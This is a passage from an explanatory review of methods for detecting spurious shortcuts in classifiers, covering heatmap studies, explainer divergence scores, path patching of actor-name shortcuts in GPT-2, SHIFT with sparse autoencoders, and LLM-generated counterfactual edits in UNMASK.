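The table shows how closely heatmaps of images with the hospital tag matched the ideal map, for models that rely on the tag and for models that don't. For heatmaps, a similarity score of 1 means the two images are identical. The team treats 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. SmoothGrad averages the gradients of many noisy copies of an image, and guided backpropagation keeps only positive signals as it works backwards through the network.

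| Method | Hands: relies on tag | does not | Knees: relies on tag | does not | Dogs: relies on tag | does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The heatmaps marked the tag when the model relied on it, but they often marked it when the model did not. For dogs, the normal model's gradient maps were closer to the ideal map than the spurious model's were. A developer seeing such a map could easily conclude that a sound model uses a shortcut.

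These highlights may be faithful. A normal model might become slightly less confident when a tag appears but keep the same prediction, and a gradient map could correctly reflect this. However, sensitivity to the tag doesn't establish that the model relies on it. Adding or removing the tag and checking whether the prediction changes would distinguish the two.

The blurred background was harder to detect. Similarity to the ideal map was only 0.13 to 0.35, so the heatmaps failed even when the user knew what to look for.

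### When the cue is missing from the image

On images without the tag, the two models' heatmaps had a similarity of 0.32 to 0.42 for three of the methods and 0.64 to 0.75 for guided backpropagation. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the heatmaps don't reveal an unknown cue. But by their own scale, 0.32 to 0.42 is only weak similarity, so the maps did differ. We don't know whether the cue caused the difference, because two normal models with different random seeds might differ just as much. The engineer also has only one model, and so can't compare heatmaps between models.

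Adebayo and colleagues also tested concept activation, which measures how strongly a class score responds to a concept that the user defines with example images. The method revealed reliance on the tag and the stripes when they tested for those concepts, but not on the blur. The scores for ordinary medical concepts, such as the wrist, did not differ significantly between normal and spurious models. A user who tests only the bones a radiologist would examine would therefore not detect the model's reliance on the tag.

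Influential examples had a similar limitation. When the test image had the cue, more of the spurious model's top-ranked training images had it too, but the user has to choose such a test image and then notice the cue. A common quality check tests whether the top-ranked examples belong to the test image's true class. The spurious models did better on this check than the normal ones, so it could make a defective model look more trustworthy. These results are for influence functions computed on a simpler linear model that imitates the network, not on the network itself.

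### What 200 people concluded

The team then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier. The scale ran from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Only some participants knew about possible spurious cues. The table gives the median answers.

| Explanation | Not told of cues: normal model | spurious model | Told of cues: normal model | spurious model |
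|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept activation | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without the warning, no group clearly rejected the spurious model. With it, only the group using concept activation did, with a median of 2.

However, the explanations had some effect even without the warning. The median rating for the spurious model fell from 4 to 3 with all three methods, and the study reports these results as statistically significant. With SmoothGrad and concept activation, people also rated the normal model higher than the spurious one. With influential examples, the median was 3 for both models, which suggests that people doubted both rather than detected the shortcut. The medians are also rather noisy, since people who knew about possible cues but saw no explanation rated the spurious model above the normal one.

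### From images to text

The similarity scores and medians don't carry over to language models, but the problem of inspecting only inputs that lack the cue does. A developer who looks only at NLI pairs with little overlap can miss a shortcut based on overlap, just as an engineer who looks only at radiographs without tags can miss one based on tags. Hybrids may help, as they did with the red square in the sheep and cow example, but Adebayo and colleagues did not test them.

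The hospital tag resembles a granular artefact, such as a rating in a review. Lexical overlap is more like the blur, because a user can look straight at the affected area without noticing the property that matters. The analogy is imperfect because the blur, unlike lexical overlap, has a definite location.

Researchers need to test separately for these false alarms on text. They could plant a token equally often with both labels, confirm that it doesn't affect the predictions, and check how often each method ranks it first. This test would also help interpret the planted-word results, because a method that always highlights unusual tokens would find every planted shortcut but also raise many false alarms. *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* makes a related criticism that earlier shortcut studies cover only extreme cases.

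### Information that people cannot see

In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replied to Adebayo and colleagues with a different test. They trained a classifier to predict whether an explanation came from a spurious or a normal model. The explainer divergence score is the classifier's accuracy on explanations from models it was not trained on. A score of 0.5 means the classifier does no better than chance, and 1 means it is always right.

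The idea comes from information theory. If half the explanations come from each type of model, the lowest average loss a classifier can achieve, in bits, is

loss = 1 − D

where D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two sets of explanations. D is 0 if the sets have the same distribution and 1 if they don't overlap at all. For example, suppose that a heatmap either marks a corner or doesn't, and that it does so for 80% of images with spurious models and 20% with normal ones. The best classifier is then right 80% of the time, and D is about 0.28 bits. Cardozo and colleagues report accuracy because their classifiers were rarely good enough for the loss to give a reliable estimate of D.

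The score has the advantage of meaning the same thing for heatmaps, influential examples and concepts. It also exposes a weakness in the earlier measures. In a simple test with artificial explanations, the known-cue measure gave a perfect heatmap 1.000 and a random one 0.965, while their explainer divergence scores were 0.823 and 0.512, respectively. The similarity scores for the radiographs varied much more, so they weren't meaningless, but a high score is hard to interpret without a random baseline.

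For the main experiment, the team used two collections of computer-generated shapes, dSprites and 3dshapes. The cue was a small square in a corner, a vertical stripe, or noise across the whole image. For each cue, the team trained 100 spurious and 100 normal models from different starting weights. They then trained the classifier on explanations from 70 models of each type and tested it on explanations from the other 30.

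| Explanation | dSprites: square | stripe | noise | 3dshapes: square | stripe | noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.72 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Influential examples | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| Extracted concepts | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.57 |

All the scores are above 0.5, so every type of explanation contained some information about whether the model relied on the cue. The best method depended on the dataset. Surprisingly, the classifier could often identify a spurious model from an image that had no cue and belonged to an unrelated class. With heatmaps on 3dshapes, it was right at least 98% of the time on such images, although Cardozo and colleagues saw no obvious sign in the heatmaps that a person could use.

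This result is compatible with the failure of the 200 participants, since an explanation can contain information that people don't notice. But it doesn't give developers a way to detect an unknown shortcut, because the team trained a new classifier for each cue, using models they already knew were spurious or normal. The classifier was given no description of the cue, but it could learn to detect it from the labelled models. Training the classifier on models that rely on the square and testing it on models that rely on the stripe would be closer to the problem of detecting an unknown shortcut.

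The classifier may also have detected a side effect of the planted cue. The cue makes one class very easy to recognise, which could change the overall size or smoothness of a model's gradients. A class that is easy for legitimate reasons might have the same effect and cause a false alarm. Including models with such a class among the normal ones would test this.

### What developers want from influential examples

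In *Towards User-Focused Research in Training Data Attribution for Human-Centered Explainable AI*, Nguyen, Bertram and colleagues (2024) interviewed ten people who worked with machine learning in areas such as health care and human resources, and asked what they would want to know about the training data. None had heard of training-data attribution. Those who built models were much more interested in the data than those who only used them. One developer suggested combining influential examples with token or feature attributions.

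The team then surveyed 31 developers, who had to investigate a mistake by a bird classifier and one by a credit-scoring model. They could choose how many training examples to see and how to define "influential": by the effect of removing the examples, changing their labels or giving them more weight. In 64% of cases, they chose to see ten examples, the most that the interface allowed, and nobody chose one or two. They had no clear preference among removing examples (38%), giving them more weight (39%) and changing their labels (23%). None of them chose the effect of removing a single example, which is what the standard influence function estimates.

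The developers' preferences often depended on what they already thought had gone wrong. For example, someone who suspected that the training images were too similar wanted to add more varied ones. So the developers were using the training examples partly to check an idea, which is easier than getting the idea from the examples.

The survey also measured preferences rather than success. Its scenarios used images and tables, and ten photographs are much quicker to scan than the long film reviews that the graduate students gave up on. Even when people choose an action, the influence scores may not predict its effect. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026), which compares deleting, upweighting and rewriting the same influential examples in language-model training, cites several studies that found only a weak match between influence estimates and the effects of such changes.

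Some developers wanted to look at groups of similar mistakes, since one error may be part of a wider problem. For text classifiers, *DISCERN* (Menon and Srivastava, 2024) uses two language models in a loop to describe systematic errors in plain sentences instead of keywords, while *UNMASK* (2026) has a language model propose possible shortcuts from the training texts. A sentence can describe a relation such as "the hypothesis repeats the words of the premise", which a list of keywords can't. But a description of where a classifier fails doesn't explain why it fails.

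## Tracing actor-name and gender shortcuts inside the model

To find out why a classifier fails, researchers in mechanistic interpretability change its internal values and measure how the output responds. Pham and colleagues did a simple version of this by switching off the word-matching heads in RoBERTa. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens went further and followed a planted shortcut from the words that trigger it to the predicted label.

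### Actor names in film reviews

Their dataset, ActorCorr, consists of IMDB film reviews in which software identified the actors' names. The team put one actor's name, such as Tom Hanks, into some positive training reviews and another's, such as Nicolas Cage, into some negative ones. They chose the actors arbitrarily, replaced each name with one of the same gender, and kept only two sentences of each review. They then fine-tuned GPT-2, a generative language model from 2019, to answer "A" for negative or "B" for positive.

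An actor's name is a more realistic shortcut than an invented token such as "#0", because names occur in ordinary reviews. The planted names were also rare, appearing in 72 of 24,862 training reviews, or about 0.3% (the study gives 0.03% in one place). For testing, the team made three versions of each of about 10,000 other reviews: one with the original name, one with the positive actor's name and one with the negative actor's. The table gives the average accuracy of four models, each trained with a different pair of actors.

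| Test reviews | Positive actor | Original name | Negative actor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 96.8% | 84.1% | 54.3% |
| Negative | 33.4% | 69.9% | 87.4% |

A name associated with the opposite sentiment to the review's lowers accuracy by 29.8 percentage points on positive reviews and 36.5 on negative ones. The team calls the average of these two drops, here 33 points, the anti-correlated accuracy change.

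The effect varied widely between names. In negative reviews, Meryl Streep's name lowered accuracy by 51 points and Morgan Freeman's by 24. When the planted names appeared in 1% of the training reviews, accuracy on negative reviews with the positive actor fell to between 1% and 7%, so the models relied on the name almost completely. At 0.1%, two of the four positive names still lowered accuracy by about 15 points each, but the other two lowered it by less than one.

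In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) found weaker reliance on actor names in the same kind of data, even though they planted the names in 5% of the reviews. Accuracy was 87.0% when the planted name agreed with the review's label, 75.9% with the original name and 57.4% when the planted name disagreed. They kept DistilBERT frozen and trained only a linear layer on the average of its token vectors. The name makes up a small part of that average, and a frozen network can't develop components that specialise in it. The planted names also disagreed with the label in some training reviews, which would weaken the shortcut further.

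### Path patching

To locate the computation that uses the name, Eshuijs and colleagues used path patching, which other researchers had developed for studying language models. It compares two versions of a review that differ only in the name:

1. Run the model on a positive review that contains the negative actor's name, and record the difference between its raw scores for "A" and "B".
2. Run it on the same review with a random name of the same gender and length in tokens, and store the output of every internal component.
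3. Run the original version again, but replace one component's output with the stored one, and let the change reach only selected later components.

Suppose the score for "A" exceeds the score for "B" by 2.0 with Nicolas Cage and by 0.5 with a random name. If replacing one component's output reduces the difference from 2.0 to 1.2, that component accounts for 0.8 of the 1.5 points that the name adds. Unlike simpler patching methods, path patching controls where the change goes, so it shows whether a component affects the answer directly or through another component.

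Besides attention heads, each transformer layer contains a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes the vector at each position separately. In 200 positive reviews, a few attention heads in the last layers had the largest direct effect. Head 11.2 (head 2 in layer 11) was the most important, followed by 10.10 and 10.6. None of the MLPs had much direct effect.

The team then repeated the procedure for paths that lead into those heads. The first MLP mattered most, and several later ones also contributed. They think the early MLP retrieves information about the actor and adds it to the vector at the name. The late heads, acting at the end of the prompt, then read this information and push the answer towards a label.

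Eshuijs and colleagues conclude that the model in effect decides on a label before it has processed the whole review. GPT-2's architecture makes this partly true, because it processes text from left to right and the vector at the name can't depend on later words. However, the heads read that vector from the end of the prompt, where information from the whole review is available, so the model could still learn to ignore the name when the rest of the review contradicts it.

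### How much of the effect the circuit reproduces

A circuit is a set of model components that together carry out a task. To test the circuit they had found, the team put a random name in the reviews but replaced the circuit's values with those the negative actor's name had produced. They left all other values unchanged. If the circuit is the whole mechanism, the model should behave as if the reviews contained the negative actor's name.

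| Test reviews | Random name | Random name with inserted circuit values | Negative actor's name | Share of effect reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 83.1% | 72.1% | 63.5% | 57% |
| Negative | 72.2% | 83.6% | 88.8% | 69% |

The circuit is part of the mechanism, but 43% of the effect on positive reviews and 31% of the effect on negative ones must depend on something else. The later MLPs are an obvious candidate, since the inserted values covered only the first MLP.

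The location of the circuit also varies. The study's appendix repeats the search in nine settings, with different actors, frequencies or types of review. Late heads and early MLPs were important in all nine, but head 11.2 was among the top three heads in only four. More components were involved when the planted names were rarer in training. A developer therefore has to search for the responsible head in each new model rather than look it up in a published study.

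### Attributing a head's output to words

The search requires a suspected name and a neutral replacement for it. Eshuijs and colleagues wanted a method that needs neither, so they developed Head-based Token Attribution (HTA). An attention head gives each token i a weight Aᵢ, multiplies the token's vector xᵢ by a learned matrix W, and adds up the weighted results. HTA measures how much each token's share of that sum favours one label over the other:

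score(i) = Σ Aᵢ · LD(xᵢW), summed over the selected heads

LD measures how much a vector raises the raw score of one label relative to the other. HTA selects the heads whose total output has a large LD, then scores each token by multiplying the head's weight on it by the LD of its vector. For example, if a head gives "Cage" a weight of 0.6 and "dull" a weight of 0.1, and their vectors favour "negative" by 2 and 3 points, the tokens score 1.2 and 0.3. "Cage" ranks higher because the head gives it more weight, even though the vector at "dull" favours "negative" more strongly.

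The scores for a head add up to its direct effect on the answer, apart from normalisation and bias terms, which the study leaves out. They don't explain why the head gives a token so much weight, and they don't include the head's indirect effects on the answer.

The team compared HTA with integrated gradients and LIME on sets of 1,000 positive reviews, each with the negative actor's name and with a random one. A good detector should give the planted name a higher absolute score than the random name. The comparison used two measures, which the study shows only as plots:

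- The area under the ROC curve is the probability that a planted name scores higher than a random name. HTA and LIME did about equally well, and both did better than integrated gradients.
- Cohen's d is the gap between the two average scores, divided by their typical spread. HTA had the largest gap overall.

A large gap helps when a developer has to choose a cut-off without knowing the right one. If the scores follow bell curves with equal spread, a gap of 4 gives an area of 99.8%. A gap of 8 can hardly increase the area, but it leaves much more room for a badly placed cut-off. HTA is also much faster than LIME because it needs only one run of the model.

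HTA had some advantage in this comparison because its inventors designed it after seeing how these models process these names. The test also compares names only with other names, so it doesn't show how often the planted name would rank first among all the words in a review. A developer who doesn't already suspect a particular shortcut would need to know that.

On reviews without planted names, HTA and LIME each ranked 29 strong sentiment words in their top five, compared with 16 for integrated gradients. HTA also gave the rating "4/10" a high score, while the other two methods gave it very low scores. But nobody changed the rating to check which method was right.

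Another example shows how HTA can mislead. For the sentence "The blame of this terrible flick lies with the director, Martin Campbell", LIME ranked "terrible" highest and HTA ranked "director" highest. The vector at "director" had probably accumulated information from the earlier words "blame" and "terrible", so its high score need not mean that the model associates directors with bad films. Eshuijs and colleagues acknowledge this problem and note that even a full stop could get the highest score if the model stores the sentence's overall sentiment there.

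### Switching off the heads

The team also switched off the heads that HTA selected and retested the model. Its accuracies matched those of the model trained with Tom Hanks and Nicolas Cage.

| Test reviews | Heads | Positive actor | Original name | Negative actor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | on | 97.7% | 82.5% | 62.9% |
| Positive | off | 89.4% | 82.2% | 81.4% |
| Negative | on | 31.6% | 72.5% | 88.7% |
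| Negative | off | 61.8% | 73.1% | 74.8% |

The average drop from a contradicting name shrank from 30 points to 6. As with the word-matching heads in RoBERTa, this result is stronger evidence of reliance than an attribution score. Accuracy with the original names barely changed, so the heads seem to have done little else useful for these reviews.

After the repair, the negative actor's name causes a drop of less than one point in positive reviews, but the positive actor's name still causes an 11-point drop in negative ones. Eshuijs and colleagues warn that later heads can compensate for heads that have been switched off.

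Changing the training is an alternative, but it reduced accuracy more in the experiment by Grunenwald and colleagues. They used invariant risk minimisation, which penalises a model for relying on features whose relationship with the label differs between groups of training data. With a strong penalty, accuracy was 72.6% with agreeing names and 67.1% with disagreeing ones, a much smaller gap than before, but accuracy with the original names fell from 75.9% to 71.6%. The method also needs training data divided into groups that differ in the strength of the shortcut.

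### Gender in professional biographies

The actor study began with a known cue, but *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) proposes a procedure, SHIFT, that doesn't require one. With SHIFT, a person can inspect the internal features behind a classifier's decisions and remove those unrelated to the task.

Their test case used Bias in Bios, a collection of professional biographies labelled by profession and gender. They trained a classifier on the internal activations of Pythia-70M, a small language model, to distinguish professors from nurses. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women. Gender therefore predicted the label perfectly, and the labels did not indicate whether the classifier should learn profession or gender.

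SHIFT relies on sparse autoencoders, the tool that Kowal and colleagues used to group training examples by theme. An autoencoder rewrites an activation vector x as a sum of features from a large dictionary, only a few of which are active at a time:

x = b + Σ fᵢvᵢ + ε

Here vᵢ is the direction of feature i, fᵢ is its strength for this input, b is a constant, and ε is what the dictionary doesn't capture. Pythia-70M's vectors have 512 numbers, and each dictionary has 32,768 features. Many of these features respond to something a person can name, whereas single neurons tend to respond to several unrelated things.

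The procedure has four steps:

1. Estimate how much the classifier's accuracy depends on each feature, and keep the features with a large effect.
2. Have a person look at the texts that activate each of these features most strongly, and at the words it makes more or less likely, then judge whether it is relevant to the task.
3. Set the features judged irrelevant to zero.
4. If necessary, retrain the classifier on the same data without those features.

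The estimate in step 1 is a version of integrated gradients applied to internal features instead of input words. It selected 67 features, and Marks and colleagues judged 55 of them irrelevant, including some that promote words associated with women.

They tested the result on equal numbers of male professors, male nurses, female professors and female nurses. In the table, "profession" is the percentage of answers that match the person's profession, and "gender" is the percentage that match the profession paired with the person's gender in training. A correct answer counts toward both percentages for male professors and female nurses, the pairs seen in training, but only toward "profession" for the reversed pairs. The last two columns therefore give accuracy as profession + gender − 50 on the pairs seen in training and profession − gender + 50 on the reversed pairs.

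| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Male professors, female nurses | Female professors, male nurses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 99.3% | 24.5% |
| 55 neurons removed, chosen with gender labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 98.7% | 52.3% |
| 55 features removed, chosen with gender labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 92.8% | 84.2% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 92.5% | 84.5% |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 95.1% | 91.1% |
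| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 92.4% | 93.6% |

The original classifier misclassified three quarters of the female professors and male nurses. After SHIFT, it classified 84.5% of them correctly, as many as when the team used gender labels to choose the features. With retraining, it performed nearly as well as a classifier trained on balanced data. The same procedure failed with neurons because the team could interpret almost none of them.

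Professors and nurses are fairly easy to tell apart by their work. Grunenwald and colleagues trained a classifier on ten other pairs of professions, then reversed the association with gender in the test data. With ordinary training, accuracy was 77.3% for rappers and paralegals but 8.4% for attorneys and paralegals. A classifier seems to rely more on gender when the two professions are more alike, although accuracy varied a lot even among similar pairs. A person judging the features will probably also find more of them difficult when the professions are similar.

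### A score for removing the cue

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, turned SHIFT into a test of the autoencoders themselves. The score is the share of the possible improvement that removing features achieves:

score = (A_abl − A_base) / (A_oracle − A_base)

A_base is the biased classifier's accuracy on balanced data, A_abl is its accuracy after the removal, and A_oracle is the accuracy of a classifier trained on the intended label without the bias. With the table's figures, SHIFT without retraining gives (88.5 − 61.9)/(93.0 − 61.9) = 26.6/31.1, or 0.86. Removing the 55 neurons gives 13.6/31.1, or 0.44.

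The score measures only average accuracy on the intended label. A classifier with a score of 0.86 can still do badly on one group, and SHIFT's accuracy on its worst group in this test was 76.0%. The score also becomes unstable if the original classifier was not very biased. With a baseline of 88% and an oracle of 93%, a one-percentage-point change in accuracy moves the score by 0.2.

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) used this score, now called spurious correlation removal, as one of eight tests for more than 200 autoencoders. It mostly reports the effect of removing 20 features, few enough for a person to realistically inspect. On Gemma-2-2B, a model with about 2 billion parameters, Matryoshka autoencoders, which learn general and specific features in the same dictionary, did best. Most other designs did worse as their dictionaries grew. A larger dictionary may split "female"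 into many narrower features, so removing 20 of them leaves more of the cue in place. Matryoshka autoencoders did not have this advantage on the smaller Pythia-160M.

Results from 2026 are also mixed. In *Aligned Training*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) tied the direction that detects each feature to the direction that reconstructs it. This improved the score at every setting on Pythia-160M. On Gemma-2-2B, it helped only when more than about 110 features were active at once; below that, standard training was slightly better. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) extended the professor and nurse test to Gemma-2-9B using a different feature-selection method. Its results were similar to SHIFT's or slightly better, so the approach is not limited to very small models.

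### Naming a feature and calling it irrelevant

SHIFT can separate profession from gender without any data that separate them because a person supplies the missing information by judging what each feature represents and whether the task needs it.

People name a feature by looking for a pattern in a handful of texts, as they do with influential examples. The texts that activate a feature most strongly may share something that its weaker activations don't. A feature may also miss some of the cases its name covers. In *SAEBench*, Karvonen and colleagues describe how a feature for words that start with "S" might respond to 95% of such words and miss the rest because more specific features respond to those instead. Removing a feature called "female" may therefore leave part of the gender cue in the model. Brzozowski and Chung also note that autoencoders trained with different random seeds often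 learn different features.

For the automated version of SHIFT, Karvonen and colleagues replaced the person with a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They compared its ratings with their own on 60 examples. Agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. If these were yes-or-no judgements and each rater said "yes" half the time, a kappa of 0.44 would mean the raters agreed on 72% of the features. The team had revised the instructions after reviewing disagreements, so agreement on new features could be lower. They found that the language model often failed to recognise that a feature was related to a concept.

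It can be hard to decide whether a feature is irrelevant, even when its meaning is clear. A feature for maternity wards, for example, is evidence that someone is a nurse, but it may also be more common in biographies of women. Whether to remove it depends on what the classifier is for. Defining an artefact requires the same judgement about the intended task, but here someone has to make it once for each feature.

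Marks and colleagues knew when they made these judgements that gender was the unwanted cue, because they had built the training data around it. Their experiment shows that people can find the features that carry a known cue, but it doesn't test whether someone unaware of the problem would remove the same ones. A fairer test would be to give the 67 features to several people who know only that the task is to identify professions, and compare their choices.

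Another limit is that people can judge only the features that the dictionary contains. *Decoding Dark Matter* (Muhamed, Diab and Smith, 2024) repeated the professor and nurse test with dictionaries cut to an eighth of their size. Accuracy on professions after the removal was 80.5%, against 88.5% with the full dictionaries, and retraining did not help. Training the small dictionaries further on texts resembling the biographies raised accuracy to 89.6%.

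Muhamed and colleagues also report that this further training improved the full dictionaries, raising accuracy on the worst group from 76.0% to 88.5%. The 88.5% can't be right if the four groups are equal in size, as the study describes. The reported accuracies of 90.2% for profession and 53.4% for gender imply an average accuracy of 86.8% for female professors and male nurses, so the worst group can't be above 86.8%. The two figures may also come from different ways of selecting features, because the 76.0% is identical to the result that Marks and colleagues got from human judgement, whereas Muhamed and colleagues used gender labels.

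A classifier can do without actor names and gender, but lexical overlap is harder to remove in this way. Marks and colleagues found features in Pythia-70M that respond to repeated sequences, so an autoencoder might well contain a feature for words that the hypothesis shares with the premise. But a model also needs to match words to infer that "The judge was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the judge". Removing the feature could damage the correct rule along with the shortcut, because the mistake lies in how the model uses the matches.

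## Checking a suspected shortcut by editing the input

A developer can also test a suspected shortcut by removing the cue from an input and checking whether the prediction changes. The result is informative only if the edit leaves the correct label unchanged, which masking "white" in tweets did not guarantee. A counterfactual edit rewrites the text to remove the cue without changing the correct label.

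Writing such edits by hand is slow, and someone has to suspect the cue first. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava use language models both to identify suspected cues and to write the edits. Their main test used BERT and RoBERTa classifiers trained on MNLI.

### From 625 candidates to ten patterns

The language model GPT-4o read MNLI pairs in batches of 40, without their labels, and proposed up to five surface patterns per batch. Each proposal included a line of Python code that checks whether a pair has the pattern. GPT-4o proposed 625 patterns for 5,000 pairs. A second language model, Qwen3-32B, compared the code with the pattern's description and sent faulty code back for rewriting. Removing duplicates and patterns whose code still failed left 172 patterns.

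The code then ran on all 5,000 pairs, so no language model had to judge whether a pattern was present. Ravuru and Srivastava tested for statistical associations between patterns and labels on 70% of the pairs, correcting for the large number of tests. Patterns that passed had to pass again on the other 30%. The researchers scored the remaining patterns by how common, how predictive and how strongly associated with a label they were, and kept the top ten.

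The strength of an association is its odds ratio:

odds ratio = (odds of the label with the pattern) / (odds of the label without it)

One of the ten patterns is true if the hypothesis contains any of 21 negation words, such as "never", "not" or "didn't". Of the pairs with such a word, 53% are contradictions (odds of 1.13). The published figures imply that about 28% of the other pairs are contradictions (odds of 0.40). The ratio of these odds is about 2.8, close to the reported 2.86.

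The introduction to *UNMASK* gives 2.86 as the odds ratio for "never" alone, but the tables show that 2.86 is the odds ratio for the whole list of words. The closest test of "never" by itself is a pattern that is true when exactly one of the two sentences contains "never", "none", "nothing" or "nowhere". That pattern has an odds ratio of 5.58.

Neither number shows that BERT uses these words as a shortcut, because BERT could label the same pairs correctly from how the negation changes the meaning of the sentence.

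### The verdict on "never"

The next step is to test the model on pairs that have the pattern but not its usual label, such as pairs whose hypothesis contains a negation word but doesn't contradict the premise. If the model predicts "contradiction" more often for these pairs than for pairs without the pattern, the pattern goes on to the editing stage. All ten patterns passed this test for both models.

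GPT-4o then rewrites pairs to remove the pattern. The Python code checks that the pattern is gone, and Qwen3-32B labels the new pair without knowing which label it should have. If either check fails, GPT-4o tries again with feedback. For each accepted edit, the shift is

Δp = p(associated label | edited pair) − p(associated label | original pair)

Ravuru and Srivastava count a pattern as confirmed if the average probability falls by more than three percentage points and the p-value is below 0.01. This test measures a change in the model's output, unlike the overlap curve fitted to influence scores.

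| Pattern | Label | Odds ratio | Shift, in points | Edited pairs | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | entailment | 3.49 | −15.0 | 106 | yes | yes |
| Over half the words shared | entailment | 3.18 | −13.2 | 188 | yes | yes |
| Shared words are over 40% of all distinct words | entailment | 3.08 | −11.4 | 141 | yes | yes |
| Negation word in the hypothesis | contradiction | 2.86 | −7.9 | 421 | yes | yes |
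| "Never", "none", "nothing" or "nowhere" in only one sentence | contradiction | 5.58 | −8.6 | 152 | yes | yes |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as the premise | neutral | 3.26 | −11.1 | 93 | yes | yes |
| "There" or a form of "be" in the premise, "no" or "none" in the hypothesis | contradiction | 5.39 | −6.8 | 78 | yes | no |
| "And", "but" or "however" in the premise, "never" or "always" in the hypothesis | contradiction | 3.35 | −6.7 | 75 | yes | no |
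| Opposite absolutes, such as "all" and "none" | contradiction | 8.05 | −10.1 | 47 | yes | no |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in the premise, "never", "none" or "no" in the hypothesis | contradiction | 10.01 | −7.4 | 27 | no | no |

The shifts must be BERT's, because RoBERTa's were below three points for the three patterns that only BERT uses. The two patterns that come closest to testing "never" passed for both models, but there is no separate result for the word alone.

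### One dataset, two models

BERT and RoBERTa were trained on the same MNLI pairs, so a method that inspects only the data gives the same result for both. If the verdicts in the table are right, that result is wrong for one of the models on three of the ten patterns. Counting can therefore identify suspected shortcuts, but finding out whether a model uses them requires testing each model separately.

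It is less clear how much the two models differ. RoBERTa's confidence intervals for the three patterns include zero, but with only 47 to 78 edited pairs, they may also include effects large enough to matter. Both models received the same edits, so testing the difference between their shifts would be easy, and more convincing than comparing their separate pass-or-fail results. RoBERTa also doesn't ignore negation in general, since the broad negation pattern passed.

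The last pattern in the table has the highest odds ratio and failed for both models. Ravuru and Srivastava take this as evidence that a strong association in the data doesn't guarantee that a model exploits it. But BERT's probability fell by 7.4 points, nearly as much as for negation words in general. With 27 pairs, they calculated a 34% chance of detecting an effect of the size they observed. At their own threshold of 0.01, the chance would be only about 15%, so the failed test doesn't rule the pattern out.

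Two models can also both get a "yes" and still differ greatly. All three overlap patterns passed for both BERT and RoBERTa, yet on the HANS pairs where the lexical overlap rule gives the wrong answer, BERT scored 9.5% and RoBERTa 80.5%. Shared words make RoBERTa more confident in entailment, but it usually doesn't follow the overlap rule when word order contradicts it.

### What else the edit changes

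Removing word overlap from an entailment pair requires new words. The hypothesis "The actor paid the judge" might become "The performer gave the magistrate money". A model must now match "actor" with "performer" and "judge" with "magistrate". If it becomes less confident, the cause could be the harder vocabulary rather than the lost overlap. A rewrite that changes the sentence as much but keeps the shared words would provide a baseline. HANS avoids the problem by keeping the shared words and changing the correct label.

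An edit can also leave part of the cue behind. In the published example, a hypothesis about temples in Nepal contradicts its premise with "neither" and "no one knows this construction style". GPT-4o replaced these with "cannot" and "is unknown". The replacements are not on the list of 21 negation words, so the code counted the pattern as removed, even though the sentence is as negative as before. If BERT responds to "cannot" as it does to "no", the measured shift understates its reliance on negation.

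The same edit removed four of the ten patterns at once, as the method normally does when a pair has several. Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that each shift is therefore an upper bound on what one pattern contributes. This matters particularly for the contradiction patterns, because any pair with the last pattern in the table also has a negation word in its hypothesis, so the shifts for those two patterns partly measure the same effect.

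The most serious risk is that an edit changes the correct label. When a person checked 50 accepted NLI edits, 45 had kept their label. The other five were borderline, for example because "never" had become "rarely", a weaker claim that may no longer contradict the premise. Suppose a tenth of the negation edits changed the correct label, and BERT rightly lowered its probability of contradiction by 80 percentage points each time. Those edits alone would produce an average shift of eight points, as large as the effect measured for negation words. This estimate is probably too pessimistic for borderline cases, but the audit covered only five edits per pattern, so it can't rule out that label changes account for a substantial part of the effect. Measuring the shift again on edits that a person has approved would settle the matter.

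Qwen3-32B can make mistakes as a judge too. On 1,350 NLI examples that people tend to disagree about, it correctly accepted or rejected a label 80.3% of the time. It could also rely on the shortcut under investigation, in which case it would tend to reject correct edits that lack the usual cue.

### Sentiment words and insults

For film reviews, the same procedure found patterns such as "contains 'bad', 'worst' or 'terrible'". Eight patterns on IMDB and five on SST-2 occurred often enough to test, and none passed the test for BERT. The average shift was 0.67 points on IMDB and 0.26 points on SST-2. Ravuru and Srivastava had expected this because sentiment words are part of the task.

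BERT may still use the word "terrible" despite this result. An edited review still has to be negative, so it expresses the same opinion in other words, and BERT apparently recognises those too. The result also applies only to the listed patterns. The ten selected for IMDB don't include ratings such as "8/10", which token attributions highlighted in that dataset's reviews.

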